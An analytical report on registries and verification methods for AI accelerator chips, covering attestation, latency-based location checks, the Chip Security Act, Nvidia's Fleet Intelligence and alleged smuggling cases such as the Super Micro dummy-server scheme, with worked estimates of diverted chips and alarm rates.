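An AI chip may have up to three kinds of identifier. The simplest is a serial number printed on the circuit board that holds the chip, or on the server that holds several boards. A customs officer or warehouse clerk can read it while the power is off, but anyone with a label printer can replace it. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that smugglers have chips relabelled in a third country before the chips go on to China (*Chip location verification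 is the new export control battleground*). He may have meant the packaging rather than the boards, but neither is hard to relabel.

A manufacturer can also store an identifier in fuses, tiny links inside the chip that the factory can burn only once, so nobody can rewrite the number later. But a registry in another country receives the number only through software on the server, and the server's operator can change that software to report a different chip's number. An IMEI in write-once memory has the same weakness.

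A secret key inside the chip solves this problem by allowing the kind of attestation the ITU suggested for phones, in which the device signs a random number. The registry sends a new number each time, so a forger can't reuse an old answer.

| Identity | Where it is | How a holder could fake it | Closest part of the phone system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | On the board or server | Replace the label | The IMEI printed on the phone's box |
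| Fused identifier | In the chip, fixed at the factory | Change the software that reports it | An IMEI in write-once memory |
| Secret key | In protected hardware on the chip | Extract the key | The secret key on the SIM |

The public evidence for cryptographic keys in current accelerators mostly concerns Nvidia. According to Transformer, modern GPUs can attest to their identity cryptographically, companies already use the technology commercially, and a demonstration for AI security purposes worked on Nvidia's H100. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also treats attestation as a capability of existing chips. Neither source establishes that every controlled accelerator has a key. A registry would need manufacturers to document, for each model, whether the chip has a key, who certifies the key and whether software on the server can read it. For models without a key,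 the registry would have to rely on serial numbers.

An AI chip registry would have to define what counts as one item. A server with eight accelerators may have one serial number on its case and a separate cryptographic key in each accelerator. If a technician moves two of the accelerators to another server, a registry that lists only servers will have inaccurate records for both. Listing each chip avoids this but requires a new entry whenever a repair replaces one.

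### What a key leaves open

If someone extracts a chip's key, an ordinary computer can use it to pass identity checks in the chip's place. The chip's holder could leave that computer in the approved data centre and send the chip abroad. A registry that checks for one identity in two places would not detect this as long as the chip never responded to an identity check from its new location. A leak of the manufacturer's signing key would be worse, because forgers could then certify chips that never existed. A complete list of manufactured chips would expose those forgeries, just as a per-device list exposes most invented IMEIs.

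A missing response is harder to interpret, because the chip may have burned out or smugglers may have disconnected it. India's register has the same problem with the 2.3 million blocked phones that never reappeared. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes licences for high-end chips, suggests verifying that any chip its holder declares broken or obsolete has been decommissioned, so that the holder can't quietly resell it. That works for reported failures if somebody inspects the dead chip, but the inspector has to rely on the printed number because the chip's key can no longer identify it.

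Attestation also doesn't reveal where a chip is, because the key works equally well in Malaysia and in China. The usual proposal for locating a chip is to have a "landmark" server at a known place send the challenge and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres from the server for each millisecond of delay.

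Suppose the registry lists a chip in southern Malaysia and the landmark server is in Singapore. If the chip's reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, and the holder can't shorten that minimum. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because network congestion can delay a reply from a chip that is where the registry lists it.

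The method is coarse near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a limit of 750 kilometres around it would include a large area of China. Distinguishing Hanoi from nearby parts of China would require landmark servers close to the data centre and very quick replies. The method also depends on the key staying secret, because the computer left behind in Malaysia would answer on time if it had a stolen key.

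IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that software-only location verification would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 25 leading chips at the top of Asterisk's 2023 price range. IAPS argues that it would work better alongside a central registry, because a measured location is of little use unless the regulator also knows where the chip is supposed to be and which chips have not responded.

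### What the registry proposals would record

Proposals for a chip registry differ mainly over who should report. Sastry and colleagues would have the companies that make, sell and resell AI chips do it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would also have these companies report, to a registry run by the United States and its allies, and argues that they are sophisticated enough to track every transfer. *Superintelligence Strategy* would have sellers provide similar information before the sale, in their licence applications. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would make the chips' owners responsible for reporting.

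| Proposal | Who would supply the information | What the registry would record |
|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Producers, sellers and resellers | Transfers of new chips meant for AI supercomputers |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Producers, sellers and resellers | Transfers and ownership from factory to destruction |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Sellers applying for a licence | The chips, their recipient and any intended transfers |
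| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Owners and data-centre operators | Each owner's chips and their locations, with an update after every sale |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Registration begins at manufacture | Serial numbers, past owners, declared use and all transfers |

Reports from sellers are easier to collect, because there are few large sellers and they want to stay in business. But these reports stop being useful once a chip passes to somebody who doesn't report. An owners' register can require regular renewals, so a holder who has secretly sold chips must either admit it or lie again each time. A registry that collected both kinds of report could compare them and investigate any sale that only one side had reported. It would still miss a sale that both sides wanted to hide, much as nobody reports a smuggled phone.

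An American registry that tracks chips after export would also face a legal difficulty because, according to Convergence Analysis, there is no precedent for enforcing the reporting of transfers between foreign organisations. An international registry could avoid this by having each country enforce reporting at home, but the countries through which chips are diverted would have to join.

Two of the proposals are fairly specific about penalties. Under *Superintelligence Strategy*, a chip found in unauthorised hands could lead to fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that governments pressure violators by coordinating export controls, cutting off chipmaking tools and design software, or denying them vendor support.

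A penalty that depends on finding the chip is weak against a skilled smuggler. It would be stronger if the registered holder were liable for failing to produce a chip on request, because the inspector would then only need to visit the place where the chip should be. That would be harsh on a company whose chips had been stolen, so the registry would need a procedure for reporting thefts, and officials would need to treat the reports with some scepticism.

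Sastry and colleagues argue that advanced chips are so hard to make that nobody could easily build a factory for untraced "ghost chips" near the state of the art. A registry that received complete production lists from the existing factories could therefore start with nearly every new chip, which would be a large advantage over the GSMA's register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates an owners' registry as highly feasible and achievable in less than a year, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates chip registries as feasible in the near term.

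These ratings are plausible for the database itself, but they are weaker evidence that its entries would stay accurate, which the database's technology can't ensure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to keep the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. This would stop an official from rewriting a chip's history, but it would also preserve any false reports.

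A registry could also collect too much information. Sastry and colleagues raise concerns about chip owners' privacy and suggest limiting registration to particular chips or to large quantities. For data centres, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a possible threshold of one megawatt, roughly the consumption of 1,000 H100s. A threshold like this would exempt small owners, but smugglers could avoid registration by keeping each purchase below it, unless the registry added up purchases by related companies.

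### Customs, sale and resale

A mobile network is a good checkpoint because the phone's user needs it every day and doesn't control it. Possible checkpoints for AI chips usually lack one of these advantages.

Customs officers can hold a shipment at the border and compare its serial numbers with the export record. They have to rely on the labels unless they have a server in which to test the chips, because a chip in a box can't respond to an electronic identity check. A smuggler can declare the chips as something else or send them through a country whose customs service has no duty to enforce American rules. Once the chips reach the country where they will be used, they don't need to pass through customs again.

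Trade statistics can help officers choose which shipments to open. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes work by the researcher Ramli that uses existing customs data to identify hidden supply chains and the intermediary countries goods pass through. An unexplained jump in imports is a good reason to look at a country or a trader. However, the statistics are totals and contain no serial numbers.

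The manufacturer and its distributors control the first sale and can record the buyer's name, but the current owner controls each later sale. A registry could require buyers to look up every used chip, as India now requires of dealers in used phones. Honest buyers would benefit because they could avoid paying for a chip that an inspector might later seize. However, a buyer involved in smuggling can skip the lookup. Penalizing such buyers afterward may not work either because, as Grunewald describes the trade, the shell companies that import the chips then disappear.

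### Updates and repairs

The manufacturer controls the firmware that runs on the accelerator, and usually the drivers that let the server use it. It could refuse updates to a listed chip anywhere in the world, which makes this the checkpoint closest to an owner lock.

However, updates are normally distributed as files, and if the same file works on every chip of a model, one approved customer can download it and pass it on. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to issue updates that install only on chips whose keys are on an approved list. Even then, a chip that misses an update keeps running its existing software. Its holder loses bug fixes and, over time, compatibility with newer AI software, which matters more if the chip is meant to last five years than if it is needed only for a single training run in the next few months.

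Refusing updates can also harm honest customers, because a data centre listed by mistake would miss security fixes along with all other updates.

Manufacturers also control warranty repair. When a faulty accelerator comes back, the service centre can read its label, test its key if the chip still works, and ask for an explanation if the sender is not the registered holder. A holder who wants to avoid this can use an independent workshop, keep spare chips or accept the loss, so the check catches careless holders more than determined ones. It may still reduce what a buyer will pay for a diverted chip, since the buyer would have no warranty on a $40,000 part.

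Service centres would be more useful as a source of corrections. If they replace a chip and don't report both keys, the registry will list a dead chip as active and a working one as missing. Phone registers already have this problem with repaired phones.

### Cloud providers

A cloud provider knows which accelerators are in its data centres and who is paying to use them, so it could report both. But it would be checking chips that it holds itself, whereas a phone is checked by the network operator and not by its owner. Companies that buy their own accelerators don't need a cloud provider, so checks by providers could miss them.

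A registry of chip locations would also miss remote use through cloud services. The Standard explains that a Chinese company can rent accelerators in another country without moving any of them. Every chip would be where the registry expected, and every attestation would be genuine. A regulator would need records of customers as well as chips to notice. The Commerce Department announced restrictions in November 2026, and World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* reports, citing CNBC's unnamed sources, that Nvidia is asking its cloud customers to guarantee that restricted companies will not use their chips remotely.

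### Inspectors

Inspectors can come from the host country, the manufacturer, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. A chip holder can refuse entry, show the inspector chips borrowed from another site, or move the real ones out after the visit.

A registry with keys would make borrowing much harder. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 accelerators at one site and has secretly sold 500 of them. An inspector picks 60 registry entries at random and asks each of those chips to answer a challenge. The chance that all 60 are still there is about 0.95^60, or 5%, so the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Borrowed chips would not help the company, because they have different keys. If the registry held only printed numbers, the company could relabel the borrowed chips and pass.

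Visits are still expensive, and Transformer describes BIS as extremely short of resources. IAPS considers remote video walkthroughs as a cheaper substitute but warns that a holder could stage them or generate the video with AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes permanent cameras whose feeds would show signs of tampering. The cameras would reveal chips being removed between visits if they cover every door and somebody watches the feeds.

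### Periodic location reports

With periodic reports, a chip must answer timed challenges every few days or weeks. The manufacturer, a regulator or a contractor could run the landmark servers, and whoever runs them controls this checkpoint. Of the seven checkpoints, only this one resembles a phone's repeated contact with a network. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found such "ping-based" checks more cost-effective than physical inspections. It recommends combining them with a small number of inspections, and IAPS suggests that an anomaly in the timings should trigger a visit or a video check.

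The holder can stop the reports by unplugging the connection. Some legitimate data centres are "air-gapped", meaning they have no link to outside networks, usually for security reasons. A registry can't treat all of them as smugglers, so it would have to inspect them. IAPS also notes that timing gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when, according to Transformer, much of the diversion happens.

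A chip that misses a report keeps working, unlike a phone that a network refuses to connect. The regulator learns that something may be wrong, and must then find the holder, get an explanation and perhaps stop future sales. The main dispute over the Chip Security Act has been how far the law should go beyond this.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The version that members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025 centred on location verification, which it would have required in covered chips within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense departments would also have studied further measures, such as tamper protection and checks on what a chip is computing, which Commerce could later have made compulsory. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that exporters would have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

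The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 in March 2026 to approve a lighter, revised text. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the text did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, allowed existing security practices to count, and let the commerce secretary waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules for reporting unauthorised movements of chips and changes of end user.

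News reports still described the bill as a tracking law. Both descriptions can be right if the bill requires companies to know where their chips are without specifying how. In November, Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) listed inspections, sworn statements by companies, and signals from the chip as acceptable methods. Eastland wrote in December that Commerce would have to require a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

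How a chip's location is established matters more than whether the rule calls it "tracking". If a sworn statement is enough, the regulator is relying on an interested party's claim, much as a mobile network relies on the IMEI a phone reports. Anyone who signs a false statement risks a perjury charge, but that deters little if the signer works for a shell company.

The bill is close to passing. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that month that the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed from congressional leaders on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

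### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia's staff reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. The demonstration on H100s and the company's later announcements also suggest that tracking is feasible, and they are better evidence than a remembered conversation.

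A more durable objection is that controls on chips could weaken security. In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that location verification would also create vulnerabilities in the systems that the chips power.

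Supporters reply that the bill requires nothing of the kind. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, backdoors and spyware. But the passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (restricting a chip to a permitted area). A company that added one voluntarily would not break that rule.

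The security objection is strong against remote shut-off, because an attacker who gained control of it could disable thousands of chips at once. It is weaker against timed challenges, which need only a signed reply that some GPUs can already give. An attacker who interfered with these challenges would falsify a location report without stopping the chip. Answering the challenges still requires one more program that outsiders can contact, so independent testing would be sensible.

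Nvidia has also disputed the need for the law. In October 2026 it called known diversion "insignificant" and "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has, Infobae reports. In March, Bill Huizenga, who leads the bill in the House, responded to the industry's claims of ignorance by saying that the diversion problem remained unsolved. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also makes a commercial argument that BIS could approve more exports if it could check where the chips went. That is reasonable in principle, but it assumes that the checks work on buyers who intend to cheat.

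### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery to check that the products are still there.

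The software is a small program on the customer's server, not a tracking device inside the chip. World Journal explains that it collects information about the GPUs and the server and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer can use the results as proof of compliance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* notes that Nvidia has marketed the software as a way to monitor the health of large numbers of GPUs, and that the location it gives is approximate. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and the delay in communications, which would make it a form of the timing method.

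This answers most of the industry's doubts about feasibility, at least for customers who cooperate. It is less clear how well the software would work against a customer who doesn't, because it runs on a machine the customer controls. Its reports are only as reliable as the part the chip itself signs. If that part includes the chip's identity and a fresh random number, faking a report requires a stolen key. But if the software only reads out serial numbers, a modified copy could report whatever the customer wanted.

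Coverage is also small. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* puts AI chip production in the millions per year, so 100,000 chips would be at most 5% of a year's production. The new requirement should raise the number, but it applies to neoclouds outside the United States, not to every company that buys accelerators for its own use.

Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what the penalty will be for ignoring it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Its most obvious option is to stop selling to buyers who don't comply. A neocloud that wants the next generation of chips therefore has a good reason to comply, just as equipment makers hand over their IMEI lists because they want access to AT&T's network, but a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear does not.

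Foster wants to close this gap with a separate bill he plans to introduce in 2027. Infobae reports that it would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. This would replace a record of locations with an allowlist, and chips would depend on a licence much as phones depend on a network. The bill would also face the same objection as kill switches, since a chip would stop being useful if somebody withdrew its licence or the licence server failed. Air-gapped data centres would need licences that work offline for a limited time, and a diverted chip could keep running until its offline licence expired.

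## How AI chips are diverted and what a registry would catch

Since late 2025, US prosecutors have charged several groups with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. The prosecutors' court papers are the most detailed public account of how diversion works. Most of the claims are still allegations, although at least two defendants have pleaded guilty. The papers cover only schemes that investigators discovered, and more careful smugglers may use other methods.

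### Buyers on paper

Export rules depend on the buyer and the destination, so a smuggler first needs a buyer who looks acceptable. A tiny company can be enough for small orders. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, whose name suggests real estate. Prosecutors allege that the people behind it sent 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped a later shipment of 50 newer H200s. The Justice Department announced charges against four people in the case in *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

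In October 2025, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and the recipients. More than $50 million of the funding came from China. Dennis reports that the local US attorney called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets. A registry that checked each new holder's finances could have questioned these purchases without inspecting the chips.

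In the largest alleged scheme, prosecutors in March 2026 accused a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor of working with a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in court papers, to divert servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* says Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that false documents presented it as their final user. A logistics company then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

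The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due in March 2027, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

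A list of serial numbers would not have exposed Company-1 when it placed its orders, because the false claim was about who would use the servers. The manufacturer would have reported the correct serial numbers and the correct buyer, so the registry would have shown no conflict.

### Third countries and new labels

The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the indictment of Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he told server manufacturers his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight companies to send the servers on to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) explains that shipping this hardware to Malaysia or Singapore required no US licence.

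The indictment describes one order of 27 servers with H100 chips, for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them leaving the Los Angeles area for Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. If that is true, the official had information that an American registry would have needed. If Malaysia had belonged to an international registry, the official could have reported the diversion there, but might have had no reason to.

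The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a similar alleged plan, in which three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them through Thailand.

The United States has since tightened the rules for this route. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for shipments of high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies and their subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. This works like an allowlist for local companies in those countries, because each needs approval before it can buy. A smuggler could still obtain a licence with false documents or move to a country the rule does not cover.

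Smugglers can also disguise the chips. In a case connected to Hsu's, prosecutors allege that people working for Fanyue Gong removed Nvidia's labels in American warehouses and relabelled the chips as products of SANDKYAN, a company that did not exist. The export papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts. A customs officer with a complete list of serial numbers could discover that no such product was on it, but only after opening the box, which the paperwork gave no reason to do. If the chip had a key, testing it would identify the chip despite the new label.

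### Dummy servers at the inspection

The alleged Super Micro scheme included an attempt to defeat serial-number checks. Prosecutors say the defendants put thousands of non-working replica servers in warehouses where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones it had bought. When the manufacturer audited one of these warehouses in August 2025, the real servers had allegedly already gone to China.

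Some of the same replicas reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Beforehand, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked them, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Sun's guilty plea makes the account more credible but does not prove what the other two defendants did.

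An inspector who checked such stickers against a registry could have found every expected number in the expected warehouse. Like a cloned IMEI, the sticker puts a genuine number on a device it doesn't belong to. Asking the chips to sign a random number would have exposed the replicas, because a dummy server has no working chip to produce the signature.

According to KEYT, the indictment also alleges that Sun sent a compliance auditor photos and videos of the staged servers while the auditor was off site, enjoying entertainment paid for by Company-1. If chips sent signed answers straight to the registry, a negligent or corrupt auditor could do less damage. But servers stored in a warehouse can't answer until somebody connects them to power and a network, so an inspector would need the right to choose some at random and have them switched on.

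### Megaspeed's missing hardware

Indonesian police found server racks but no GPUs when they searched premises used by the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. The racks appeared never to have been used. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) relies on an unnamed Indonesian official, who said investigators believed that much of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had passed through Indonesia to China, possibly by private jet.

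Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. A registry would provide a list to compare such a census with, and an inspector who found an empty rack could look up how many chips should be there. Given the allegations about dummy servers, it would be sensible for the census to include testing the chips as well as reading their labels.

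The official response to Megaspeed shows the limits of listing companies instead of chips. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the US investigation began in 2024 and that in June 2025 Nvidia put the company on an internal list of customers it would not sell to. About 17 months later, in November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not find that any diversion occurred.

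The Entity List is a blocklist of companies, and it does not show where the hardware they have already bought is. A smuggler can also evade it by registering a new company, which is easier than changing a phone's IMEI because that requires the right software. Listing Megaspeed's affiliates along with Megaspeed helps, but only against companies that investigators already know about.

### How many chips

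The cases give a rough minimum for the number of diverted chips. Dennis adds up the values in four of them and gets about $974 million: $510 million for the Super Micro case, $300 million for Lui's, $160 million for Hsu's and $3.89 million for the one in Tampa. These figures are not fully comparable, because the Tampa figure measures payments and Hsu's includes attempted exports.

We can convert these values into numbers of chips using the price of Lui's order. The 27 servers cost $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. If each held eight H100s, a common arrangement, that is about $35,000 per chip, including a share of the server's other parts.

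The number of diverted chips depends mainly on how much of the suspected buyers' hardware went to China. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

| What the estimate includes | Value | Chips at $35,000 each |
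|---|---|---|
| The values from the four cases | $974 million | About 28,000 |
| The same, plus everything else Company-1 bought | $2.96 billion | About 84,000 |
| The same, plus everything Megaspeed imported | $7.56 billion | About 215,000 |

The first row is the best supported, although most of it rests on allegations. The second assumes that all of Company-1's servers left Southeast Asia, which prosecutors have not claimed. The third is an upper limit for these buyers, not an estimate of smuggling, because no authority has shown that Megaspeed's hardware went to China. It could also count some servers twice if one buyer supplied another.

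The price is also uncertain. Servers with newer B200 chips usually cost more than those with H100s, so the $510 million may have bought fewer chips than calculated. Hsu's chips may have been cheaper because they were not part of complete servers. At half the assumed price, the first row would be about 55,000 chips, and at twice the assumed price, about 14,000.

Prosecutors in Singapore have charged five people and six companies over servers that were later moved to Malaysia. Two of the companies bought 917 servers in 41 transactions for a total of more than $100 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. That is about $109,000 per server, well under half of what Lui allegedly paid. The authorities say the servers may have contained Nvidia chips but do not claim that all of them did, so the table leaves them out. A registry that listed the chips in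 each server could have shown investigators which ones contained Nvidia chips.

These figures exclude undiscovered schemes. If investigators had found half of all diversion, the first row would double to 56,000 chips, but there is no good basis for estimating the share they found.

### What each check would have exposed

The table compares the routes, assuming the registry already has every chip's serial number and, for chip models that have a key, a certificate for that key.

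| Route | A list of serial numbers | A check of the chip's own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Shell or pass-through buyer | Would miss it, because the buyer's name matches the sale | Would expose it if the chips had to answer from the declared site |
| Shipment through a third country | Would expose it only if somebody reported the numbers along the way | Would expose it if the chips had to answer timed challenges after delivery |
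| New labels and false descriptions | Would help only if an officer opened the box | Would expose it if the officer could run the chip |
| Dummy servers with the expected stickers | Would miss them | Would expose them |
| Empty racks | Would expose them if an inspector visited | Would expose them, even without a visit |
| Remote rental | Would miss it | Would miss it |

In the first two routes, the identity check detects diversion through missing reports. A diverted chip is unlikely to report from China, and smugglers can't send its report from Malaysia unless they have extracted its key. The registry therefore needs a rule for flagging chips that fail to report, applied soon after delivery.

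Large shipments can disappear quickly. The $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in spring 2025 would be about 1,800 machines at Lui's price, and they left within a few weeks. A monthly report would probably have come too late to stop them, but it could have raised an alarm in June, two months before the manufacturer's audit and about six months before the Commerce Department's inspection.

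Company-1 had a ready excuse, because it was supposedly keeping the servers in storage. Honest buyers do store servers while they wait for a building or an electricity connection. If the registry exempted stored chips from reporting, smugglers would claim theirs were in storage. The registry could instead set a deadline for the first report and inspect the chips of any buyer who asked for more time.

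Convergence Analysis expected a globally enforced registry to reduce smuggling immediately. The cases support this only if the registry checks chips after delivery. A registry that only recorded sales would deter some careless buyers and help investigators reconstruct a scheme later, but it would have recorded Company-1's purchases as normal.

Remote rental defeats both checks because no chip moves, so only the cloud providers' customer records could reveal it.

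### Nobody reports a diverted chip

A phone blocklist depends on theft victims to report their losses. But when a company diverts a chip, the buyer has agreed to the sale, the smuggler has been paid and the new user has the hardware, so they all want the registry to keep showing the old address.

The manufacturer may legally be a victim. Singapore's case concerns false statements to Dell, Asus and Super Micro about the servers they were supplying. But a manufacturer that has been paid may not learn of the deception for months, if ever, and may prefer not to investigate a good customer. In the Super Micro scheme, a co-founder of the company allegedly helped the buyer deceive its compliance staff. Manufacturers' reports are therefore useful, but they can't replace checks by someone with no stake in the sale.

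Some chip owners would report a loss. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks the location of its own AI chips to protect them from theft. Such an owner, like someone who has lost a phone, wants its property back, and a blocklist could help it recover stolen chips. When owners themselves divert chips, the closer precedents are the registers in Pakistan and Bangladesh, which the state uses to look for smuggled phones that nobody will report.

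### Fewer items, each worth more

There are billions of phones, mostly used by individuals who may share them, sell them or forget about them. Factories make millions of AI chips a year, and large companies buy many of them in bulk. Convergence Analysis estimated before the 2024 US election that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. The government would therefore need only two or three companies to cooperate in registering new chips, whereas the GSMA has to deal with phone manufacturers all over the world.

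The difference in value matters even more for enforcement. Indian police may spend hours on the telephone to recover one phone. At Lui's price, a single server is worth well over a hundred expensive phones, and his order of 27 was valuable enough to justify a criminal investigation on its own. A chip registry could therefore follow up alarms that a phone registry would have to ignore.

Smugglers can also spend more on deception because AI servers are worth far more than phones. A phone thief would not build a replica of a stolen phone to fool an inspector, but the alleged conspirators in the Super Micro case made or bought thousands of dummy servers. If a diverted server is worth $281,000, hiding its absence for a few thousand dollars is a small expense. A registry's checks have to work against smugglers with much larger budgets than phone thieves.

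### An invented registry of 100,000 chips

Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips and smugglers have diverted 2,000 of them. These numbers and the percentages below are hypothetical and show how the result depends on who has to report. A 2% diversion rate is plausible, since the lowest estimate of 28,000 chips would be about 1.4% of an annual production of two million.

A blocklist can catch a diverted chip only if somebody has reported it. If 2,000 chips are diverted and people report 5% of them, the blocklist contains 100. If 10% of those 100 later reach a checkpoint, such as a repair centre, the registry finds 10. Even if all 100 reached a checkpoint, the registry would miss the 1,900 that nobody reported.

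Suppose every chip must send a signed report each month. If 95% of the 2,000 diverted chips fail to report, the registry gets 1,900 true alarms. If 1% of the 98,000 other chips also fail to report, because of repairs or network faults, it gets 980 false alarms. About 66% of the 2,880 alarms are then true.

That share depends heavily on how reliably honest holders report. The next table changes only their failure rate.

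| Honest chips that fail to report | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,900 | 95% |
| 1% | 980 | 1,900 | 66% |
| 5% | 4,900 | 1,900 | 28% |
| 10% | 9,800 | 1,900 | 16% |

The registry detects the same 1,900 diverted chips in every row, but at a 10% failure rate, about five of every six alarms concern an honest holder. Automatically cutting off support for silent chips would then punish far more honest customers than smugglers. A higher failure rate would be tolerable if an alarm led only to a question or an inspection.

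The registry could also wait for a second missed report. If half of the 980 chips that hadn't been diverted were back online the next month, and all 1,900 diverted chips failed to report again, about 80% of the chips that missed both reports would be diverted ones. The extra month would give a smuggler more time to place another order, so the registry might ask for an explanation after the first missed report and suspend new sales after the second.

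Investigators would have fewer cases than alarms, because chips tend to stop reporting in groups. One network failure at a large data centre could cause all 980 false alarms, and a single phone call might explain them. Diverted chips would also tend to disappear in groups, since smugglers buy whole servers. Investigators would therefore work from a list of sites and companies, which is much shorter than a list of chips.

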